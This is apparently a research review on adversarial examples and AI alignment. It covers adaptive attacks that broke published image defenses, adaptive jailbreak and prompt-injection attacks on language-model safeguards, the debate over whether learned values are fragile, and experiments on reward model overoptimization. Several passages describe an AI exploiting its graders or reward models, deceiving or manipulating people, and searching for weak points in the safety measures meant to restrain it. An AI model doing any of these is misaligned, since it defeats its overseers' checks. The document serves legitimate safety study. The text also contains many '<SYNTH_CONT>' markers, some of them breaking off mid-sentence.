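To look for hidden failures, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradient. It moves every pixel up or down at random, measures the loss, measures it again with every move reversed, and uses the difference to estimate how to change the picture. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to less than 10 percent, from 75 percent in their version of its original test. Only 0.2 percent of pictures fooled an adversarially trained network under this attack but not under projected gradient descent. Because the two attacks work so differently, their agreement is fairly good evidence that adversarial training wasn't hiding many errors.

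Uesato and colleagues got their most striking result against a network that removes suspicious noise from pictures before classification. This defense had won a competition in which more than 100 attacks were made without knowledge of it. It kept 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker targeted only the classifier. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers attacked the noise remover and the classifier as one network, using projected gradient descent, an existing method.

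They suggested asking whether a given test would have found failures if any existed. A designer can often answer that by looking at how the defense works, without first knowing whether the model is robust.

### Thirteen more defenses

Designers took the criticism seriously. Almost none tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and broke or weakened all of them. They reported on every defense they had selected and sent their findings to the designers. All but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

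One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. They claimed 50 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. The same kind of network, adversarially trained without this defense, keeps more than 40 percent accuracy, so the defense made the network less robust.

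Asymmetrical adversarial training was a much better defense. It used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. But the designers' attack wasted part of its budget by trying to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it needed to fool only one. Correcting this cut accuracy from 30 to 11 percent for one version and from 55 to 37 percent for another. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining robustness was probably real, though lower than adversarial training alone provides.

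Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke someone else's defense but had not adjusted it to their own. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

The following month Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four different attacks with no settings to adjust, and counts a picture as correctly classified only if none of them makes the classifier get it wrong. Croce and Hein had found that some of the attacks failed badly against certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack made results comparable and ruled out many careless claims. It was still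 a popular test in July 2026, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

AutoAttack is still a fixed test, and it can overestimate the robustness of a new defense, as it did with the multi-resolution ensemble. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard gives each of more than 120 models both an AutoAttack score and the best known estimate of its robustness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break such defenses on their own. If they can, designers could have an adaptive attack for every new defense without waiting for a human expert.

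Researchers also kept making elementary mistakes. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defense presented at a leading security conference. An attack should lower a network's accuracy, but the designers' own attack raised it from 92 to 100 percent on the pictures tested. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

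### What a failed search is worth

The same reasoning applies to tests of any safety measure, such as a filter for dangerous requests or a monitor that watches an AI system for misconduct. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the measure has a serious flaw. If a search would find such a flaw only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 47 percent. If the search would find it 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5 percent.

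In 2019, Carlini and colleagues set out what a strong search requires. The tester should assume that attackers know everything about the defense except a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a password, an old rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The designers should also try as hard as they can to break their own defense, because people who have spent months on one easily come to believe in it. In their 2017 test of detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the defense only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear, because other researchers were citing the test to justify studying such a weak attacker.

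A defense is called certified if it comes with a proof that no attack within a set limit can change its answer for a given picture, which removes the need to search for attacks. In the weighted-sum example from the linear explanation, changes of up to 8/255 to each input could shift the score by at most 0.96. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", no changes within that limit can turn the answer from "cat" to "dog" for a picture that scores 1.5.

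For a deep network, finding the exact worst case usually takes far too long. Designers of certified defenses replace it with an easier calculation whose answer is at least as bad as the true one, then train the network to keep the two close together. This gives a limit from the other side:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}$$

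Athalye and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't apply to certified defenses, which is why they left those defenses out. But a certificate covers only the changes named in it, so a proof about small changes to pixel values doesn't cover a slight rotation of the picture. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) cites an experiment in which taking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72 percent. A certificate also requires a mathematical definition of failure, which is easy to write for a wrong label and hard to write for harmful advice.

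The demand for adaptive attacks can also be too strict. Some safety measures face no one trying to defeat them, and a measure that fails against an expert may still prevent most accidents. Modern Descartes thought that people protecting a real system should worry about crowds of internet users trying silly things before they worry about a sophisticated adversary. Athalye and colleagues argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a network more robust. That is right if the question is whether the network has errors, but a company may be quite safe if each successful attack costs the attacker more than it is worth.

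In the talk, Carlini repeated the 2019 argument that if a strong adversary cannot make a system fail, that is evidence the system won't fail by chance. He applied it to models that might happen to learn to deceive their users. When there is no attacker, the importance of a successful attack depends on what else might search for weaknesses. The adversaries that beat KataGo came from ordinary training, yet they adapted to each repair. A safety measure meant to restrain a capable AI system might face an even better-informed search, because the system could know how the measure works.

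### Defenses for language models

By 2025 the same pattern had appeared in defenses meant to stop language models from giving forbidden answers or obeying instructions planted by outsiders. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Carlini co-wrote, covers twelve recent defenses. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attackers who adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The paper blames tests that used fixed lists of old attacks or attackers with little computing power, and concludes that claims of robustness need to be tested against much stronger attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same criticism of many academic tests and describes adaptive tests of the defenses considered for Gemini.

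Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, think the problem is now harder than it was for images. Without a perturbation budget or a formal definition of harm, designers have little to base a proof on. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that outsiders will also do less checking. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published defenses in the earlier work, but testing large language models costs so much that few will have the means or the motive to do the same.

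Rando and colleagues also considered reasons for optimism. A chat model only has to avoid certain answers, a point much like Christiano's about keeping a wide margin. Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough to tolerate, and newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The researchers replied that people can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, and that most progress has been on typical attacks, with very little on the worst case. The best safeguards of July 2026 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's comparison and may have narrowed that gap. How far depends on how hard the testers searched, so the estimated cost of a break is more informative than the number of failed attempts.

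Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples, on which the field had written more than 9,000 papers with limited progress. Carlini said text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker can change a passage in far fewer ways than a picture, but worried more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defense worked. Carlini could evaluate a new defense for image classifiers in about two days, and knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

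## The argument over machine-learned faces and human values

One alignment plan is to have a machine learn from data what people value, then act on what it has learned. This plan might depend on solving adversarial examples. Alignment researchers argued about this for years, mostly in blog posts and comments. They kept returning to pictures of human faces, which machines had learned to produce almost perfectly.

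### Smiley faces and nostrils

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future guided by goals that omit part of what people care about would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, if designers forgot that people get bored, a powerful machine might repeat one pleasant experience forever.

Before this dispute, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the goal of more advanced machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with this goal would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an advanced machine would read expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture of a smile wouldn't fool it. Adversarial examples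 weaken that reply, because networks that label ordinary photographs almost perfectly are still easy to fool, but they don't show that a machine would settle on smiley faces in particular.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument in 2019. She compared a list of human values that omits consciousness to a description of a face that omits the nostrils. People make that kind of mistake when they write descriptions by hand. Machine-learned faces are imperfect too, but they usually look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values would have similarly mild flaws, and that a future built on them might still be wonderful.

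Grace's other objection was that a small error in a machine's values matters most if the machine takes over the world suddenly and keeps those values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can go on correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that law and social pressure already restrain corporations and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. She considered the size of these effects an empirical question and had seen little analysis of it.

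### How close is close enough?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two descriptions of a good future might seem nearly the same to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation, or the reverse. Nobody knows which measure of distance is right, or how to write it down. Yudkowsky had brought up adversarial examples in this dispute, and one reader thought he was making the same point as Wentworth. The altered panda is a good example, since people see almost no difference between two pictures that the network classifies differently.

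Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the exchange about a year later. He thought people were arguing past each other because they hadn't said what kind of error they meant or what the machine would do with its flawed values. He cited a result that makes the issue more precise. Let $u$ be the true value of an option and $\hat u$ the machine's estimate, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$. If $x^*$ is the best option and $x'$ is the one the machine rates highest, then

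$$u(x') \;\ge\; \hat u(x') - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat u(x^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\epsilon$$

Value isn't fragile when a machine's estimates of it are never off by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, because the option the machine rates highest is then at most 4 points worse than the best one.

The condition has to hold for every option, however strange. Suppose the estimates are within 2 points for 999 options out of 1,000, and the remaining option is worth 5 but gets a rating of 103. The average error is about 2 points, yet the machine will choose the terrible option every time. Adversarial examples are errors of this kind, and tests on ordinary data miss them, so Grace's evidence about faces doesn't establish the condition.

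Wentworth sketched another way to judge which errors matter. Some changes to the best possible state of the world would reduce its value steeply, while others would hardly affect it. Slightly wrong values do little harm if circumstances limit the machine to changes of the second kind. Wentworth said the sketch had many problems, but it explains why two people can agree about how wrong a machine's values are and disagree about the danger.

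### Adversarial and extremal Goodhart

The reader who connected Wentworth's point to adversarial examples also saw a reason for hope. Goodhart's law covers several ways that optimizing for a measure can spoil it, two of which are relevant here.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks a goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values, because extreme cases are unlike ordinary ones. A gardener may notice that plants grow better with more water, but giving a plant as much water as possible will drown it. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal learns what the measure is and arranges to score well on it, like a student who memorises leaked exam answers without learning the subject.

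The reader classed adversarial examples under adversarial Goodhart. These examples prove that human and machine concepts sometimes differ dramatically, but the differences might be so rare that only somebody looking for them would find one. An AI that pursues its imperfect idea of the good goes to an extreme without trying to fool itself, and that extreme might be fine.

As a test, the same reader suggested finding the picture that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" response. If that picture looks like a cat to people, the utopia a machine rates highest might be good too. The reader then found a seemingly discouraging answer in a guide to visualising networks. Simply optimizing a picture to excite a neuron produces noise and meaningless fine patterns.

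Salvatore and colleagues came close to running this test in 2026, when they searched for images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The search produced recognisable animals only with the most robust networks, and only for a few classes. Even passing the test wouldn't prove much, since the multi-resolution ensemble passed a similar one and still had little robustness.

The distinction between the two kinds of Goodhart depends on who is searching and why, but a gradient search works the same way whatever the motive. The power of the search matters more. If one option in a billion has a disastrously inflated score, a system that considers 1,000 random options has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while a system that follows the gradient of the score may go straight to it.

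KataGo gives the reader's hope some support. At every move it searches for positions that its own network rates highly, and this has made it superhuman. Its misjudgement of rings did serious damage only when an adversary looked for the flaw. But during training, the results of the games KataGo played using this search kept correcting the network. A machine that gets one chance to act on its idea of a good future would have no such correction.

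### Trees are easier than values

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered Wentworth more directly. He argued that simple hand-written rules for vision would be fragile too, yet machine learning handles vision well. Shah explained adversarial examples much as Ilyas and colleagues had, saying that networks learn concepts that are "predictive, just not about things we care about". He attributed this to the data, and predicted that a system would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as people have if it saw objects in many more conditions, could touch and hear them, and could see what happened when it acted on them.

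Later evidence bears on only part of this prediction. CLIP's training was more varied, but attackers could still fool it with tiny changes to images. CLIP couldn't touch or move anything, though, so Shah could still be right about richer experience.

Wentworth accepted the prediction for trees but didn't expect it to extend to values. People mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree about what is good. The concept of a tree helps a system predict what it will see, but a system could in principle predict the world without treating anything in it as having goals or values. Values also concern situations that will never happen, so no record of the actual world can fully capture them.

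Shah and Wentworth disagreed most deeply about what safety research is for. Shah was predicting what machines would probably learn, while Wentworth thought a probable success was of little use if nobody could check it. Another commenter objected that the aim is to save the world, whether or not anyone verified the method. Wentworth replied that an engineer responsible for the world's largest bridge wouldn't rely on the record of earlier bridges without running simulations of the new one. Shah also wanted a system that tries to help people, as a personal assistant does without fully knowing its employer's values, rather than one that guesses their values and then maximizes them. If such a helper asks before doing anything irreversible, people can correct its errors, as Grace had hoped.

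### Soares asks for the maximally facelike image

Grace repeated the comparison in October 2022, in a list of objections to the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. She wrote that human faces are "fragile" too, in that a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but that systems trained to imitate faces don't leave out noses. She linked to faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator scores how real they look.

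Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Grace's pictures were typical faces, but Soares wanted to see the picture the machine rates most facelike, because he expected a powerful AI to look for whatever scores highest on its goal.

A typical face and the highest-scoring picture can differ even when the classifier has learned its task perfectly. Take an invented case in which one number $x$, the contrast between the eyes and the skin around them, describes each picture. Among faces $x$ averages 1, and among other pictures it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the two groups are equally common, the best possible classifier scores a picture by the logarithm of the odds that it is a face:

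$$\text{score}(x) = 25\,(x - 0.5)$$

A generator that imitates faces will produce pictures with $x$ between about 0.6 and 1.4 in 95 percent of cases. A picture with $x=1$ scores 12.5. A picture with $x=10$ scores 237.5, although it is 45 standard deviations from the average face and would look nothing like one. More contrast is evidence for a face within the range the classifier trained on, so the score is correct within that range. But the score keeps rising outside it, so a system that maximizes the score will leave the range at once.

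One commenter thought Soares's request was confused. To an engineer, the most facelike picture might mean the image the generator produces from its most probable random inputs. The inputs follow a bell curve centered on zero, so the most probable value for each is zero. The commenter set them all to zero in StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known GAN, and posted the result, a normal human face.

The image shows that the generator has nothing monstrous at its centre, but it doesn't answer Soares, because nobody had searched for the picture that a discriminator or classifier rates highest. The commenter recognised that Soares probably meant such a search, but asked why it mattered when nobody uses these models that way. A defender of Soares replied that someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to judge essays, and gains little from being able to produce typical ones. Looking for the most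 probable essay wouldn't help either, because, according to the same commenter, a language model's most probable text is a single word, or one word repeated if the length is fixed.

### Sampling good plans

The comments then turned to which kind of system a powerful AI would resemble. One of Grace's defenders thought it might make plans in the way that diffusion models make pictures. A generative model would propose realistic futures, and a learned judge would push the proposals towards good ones. In the example with eye contrast, this means looking for the $x$ that maximizes

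$$\log p(x) + s \cdot \text{score}(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among real faces and $s$ is the weight given to the judge. The answer works out as $x = 1 + s$. With a weight of 0.2, the picture is an ordinary face with slightly striking eyes. With a weight of 5, $x$ is 6, which is 25 standard deviations from the average face. Grace's defender acknowledged the same effect in planning programs, where giving the judge more weight produces plans with higher scores that are increasingly unrealistic.

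Soares's defender said that this safeguard trades quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, because the desired pictures are common in the training data. He argued that most good futures would look very strange to people today, so a system that keeps to typical plans couldn't reach them. His testable prediction was that if a diffusion model is trained on every kind of picture except faces and then guided by a face classifier, the faces it makes will be nightmarish or very hard to get right. Grace's defender replied that the generator and the judge would improve together, and that people plan for strange futures without much trouble.

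A third commenter noted that a GAN's generator learns to make good faces even though it optimizes against a learned model, the discriminator, which rates how real its pictures look. This works because the discriminator keeps learning from real pictures. If the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the commenter predicted, strange pictures would appear. The same could happen to an AI system that keeps optimizing for a learned score after its developers stop giving it human feedback.

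Both sides agreed that generators produce convincing faces and that an unrestricted search for the highest score would probably produce something horrible. Grace's defender thought this showed that engineers can avoid the problem by using the models properly. Soares's defender thought engineers avoid such searches because they know the searches fail, as Soares had argued.

The comparison with faces also leaves out motivation. Several commenters said the alignment problem had always been whether a clever machine would care about what people value, not whether it could learn it. Others disputed this history by quoting Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning getting across what a word like "good" covers. If the difficulty is communication, Grace's faces are evidence that it is smaller than people feared. They provide little evidence about motivation,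 because a system can model human values accurately and use the model to manipulate people.

### Turner's two children

In 2022 Turner and Garrett Baker argued that adversarial inputs are fatal only to designs in which one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. The actor optimizes only for a high score. If the system is meant to make diamonds, the actor will look for any plan that makes the grader report a lot of them, whether or not the plan would produce any.

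Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would rate as working hard. At first he would study in either case. A son who cares about her ratings then notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously approves of plans that bring her near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, until he is looking for whatever strange behaviour would make her give an absurdly high rating. A son who values hard work has no reason to look for her mistakes.

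Choosing the best-rated of many plans makes this problem worse, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. The increase is this modest only if errors follow a bell curve, as the calculation assumes. Turner expected graders to have a few very large errors instead, as image classifiers do.

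He didn't think a better grader would help, because even a panel of people who spent 5,000 years on each plan would have weaknesses that some plan could exploit. He thought the problem was just as hard for simple goals, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, and concluded that it came from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

Turner wanted agents that value the thing itself. He described values as influences on an agent's decisions, which don't have to be perfect or robust. Someone who likes sweets will still like them after losing one small habit connected with them, and doesn't try to maximize the activity of whatever part of their brain responds to sweets. A thoughtful agent that wants diamonds would predict that tricking itself would lead to fewer diamonds, and so would avoid doing it.

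### Getting the right value in

Shah agreed that a machine with good values would avoid the problem, but asked how anyone would produce one. During training, people might reward a machine for making pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real diamonds, and the machine could come to value such pictures. Or it could learn to value pretty, transparent stones and later cover the world in quartz. All of the machine's planning would then serve the mistaken value, and there would be no grader left for it to trick. In Christiano's terms, a benign error during training would have become a malign failure.

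Shah also doubted that valuing diamonds directly removes the search for errors. A machine that runs diamond factories might consider a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and it would then have to decide whether the result still counts as diamond. Every search for a cheaper process is therefore partly a search for weak points in the machine's concept of a diamond. Shah's other point was that a grader doesn't need to withstand every conceivable plan if it is robust enough that the particular actor it grades can't find its errors.

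A reader defended Turner by separating how an agent makes decisions from how people train it. The reader argued that training can give an agent the wrong value or, if the agent is designed around a grader, the wrong grader. But the design with a grader also has an actor working to exploit that grader, so it has strictly more problems. Shah replied that the number of problems matters less than their size. Turner had excluded training from his argument from the start, and accepted that developers might use a grader to train an agent that doesn't itself seek high grades.

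Turner's argument limits what adversarial examples can show. They are good evidence against giving a powerful system a fixed learned score to maximize, but weaker evidence against a system whose training used such a score, because it may not have learned to maximize that score. Shah's examples of pictures and quartz are more like the shortcuts in image classifiers, which also arise in training without anyone searching for a model's mistakes.

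### Is training an adversary?

Quintin Pope, who shares much of Turner's view of how values form, extended the argument in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think like computer-security experts, who assume that somebody will look for every flaw. Pope replied in the comments that the principles governing how training works aren't adversaries and don't "think back". A misaligned AI would think back, in his view, but it has to exist first, and the task is to avoid making one.

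Pope also thought the field had made enormous progress on getting systems to do what their designers meant. He cited an experiment on the language model RoBERTa. Given a small set of examples, the model tended to learn shortcuts if it had received little general training, but tended to learn the proper linguistic rule if it had received much more.

One commenter agreed that training has no intent to deceive, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the training data. If most of the programs that score well have the wrong goals, developers need a security expert's caution when they choose the training data and the scoring method, even though nothing opposes them yet. The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals is a small example of how a search can find the wrong program without an adversary. RoBERTa turned out better, but neither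 case provides much evidence about which outcome is more likely for a far more capable system.

Davis similarly argued in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that developers may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned a strange set that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out some obvious birds. This is worrying even if no adversary ever appears, because people who misunderstand what their machine has learned can't plan around it.

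### The premises

Each position depends on at least one claim about systems that nobody had built when the argument took place.

| Position | What it needs to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Learned values go wrong mildly, or people can correct them in time | Generated faces support mild errors in typical cases. The speed of correction depends on institutions as well as technology |
| Soares | A powerful AI will maximize something like a learned score, and the maximum will be far from what people meant | The second claim holds for ordinary image classifiers. The first is a forecast about design |
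| Turner | No grader will withstand a capable actor, and training can produce a value close enough to the intended one | Attacks on image classifiers and KataGo support the first claim. The second had no direct test |
| Pope | Broad training usually leads a system to the intended rule | Mixed: RoBERTa supports it, but larger image datasets rarely remove shortcuts |

Most of these claims are empirical, and researchers could test some of them on existing systems, for instance by measuring how far a model can optimize against a learned reward before its output gets worse. The claim that capable systems will maximize a score is harder to test in advance, because it depends partly on what developers choose to build. Wentworth's demand for verification is a view about how much risk is acceptable, not a prediction. Grace thought a future somewhat short of the best one might count as a success, and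 an experiment can't decide that either.

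## Optimizing against a learned reward model

Developers of chat models routinely train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use its score to train another model or to select among that model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize for this score before the answers get worse. The experiment is the most direct test of whether a learned measure fails when something optimizes for it.

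### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the decline requires a standard other than the reward model's own score. Gao and colleagues could not afford as many human comparisons as the experiment needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels.

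They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and scored them with the gold model. The answers came from a version of GPT-3 trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. In best-of-$n$ selection, this model generates $n$ answers to a question and the proxy is used to select the highest-scoring one, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy's score.

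One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters made these selections:

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

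The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten, but among a hundred it scored a wrong answer much higher. Results for a single question are erratic, and the gold model also made a mistake on this riddle, scoring the pothole above the sponge. The pattern is much clearer when averaged over many questions.

### Distance and the two formulas

To say how much optimization has taken place, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

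$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimization. KL is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the optimized system favours answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ there is a simple formula, which for 16 answers gives

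$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \log 16 - \frac{15}{16} \approx 1.84 \text{ nats}$$

KL behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers used its square root, $d$. For best-of-16, $d$ is about 1.35. They set the starting model's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fitted the gold score after optimization:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

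In both, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization spoils it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}} \qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

The maximum gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond these points, the answers are worse than with no optimization.

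With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers achieves 90 percent of the possible gain, while choosing from 60,000 achieves only two-thirds of it. In the real experiment, the proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

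Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable, because it can't hold near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

KL is also a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

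### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of size.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

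Weak evidence suggested that two proxy reward models with the same error on ordinary test comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. If so, this would favor the narrow reading, because ordinary progress would also make reward models more robust, which did not happen with image classifiers under attack.

Optimizing a larger model did not lead to more overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models. They also warned that their formulas may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

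Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the decline in the gold score but did not improve the score at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training looks more promising on paper. Suppose developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances simply add up, the final score is

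$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. But it agrees with the observation that face generators stay realistic because the discriminator keeps learning.

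### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both bell-shaped with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise contribute equally to the variance in a proxy's score, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality they observed mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were usually better may give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

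Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied such methods, using GPT-4 to judge the results. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

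### How close this is to an adversarial example

In both cases a search finds inputs that a network misjudges, even though the network does well on ordinary ones. The two cases are otherwise mostly different. The tornado is a different answer from the sponge, not a good answer slightly altered. Nobody is attacking the reward model. Best-of-$n$ doesn't use a gradient, and the starting model could have written every answer it selects. Some of the misjudged answers may just be unusual, and a person can also misjudge something far outside their experience.

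The experiment therefore fits better with the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that a determined search will find errors in anything that sometimes errs. That argument is enough to support the misalignment reading's claim about optimization pressure, though the experiment doesn't show that reward models have the extreme sensitivity of image classifiers. The same curves also show a real gain from moderate optimization, which supports the view that learned values will go only mildly wrong, provided that somebody knows when to stop. The experiment used the gold model's scores to tell when that was, but in practice people have to judge it, and Gao and colleagues left out the cases where people are fooled.

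### Which alignment methods reward a model for fooling another

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean called a reward model a "helper", meaning a model that developers use to train or check the main one. They went through the leading alignment methods and asked whether the main model could exploit the helper's errors and whether it would have any incentive to. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements:

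| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and other AI assistance for human judges | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing and inspecting the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

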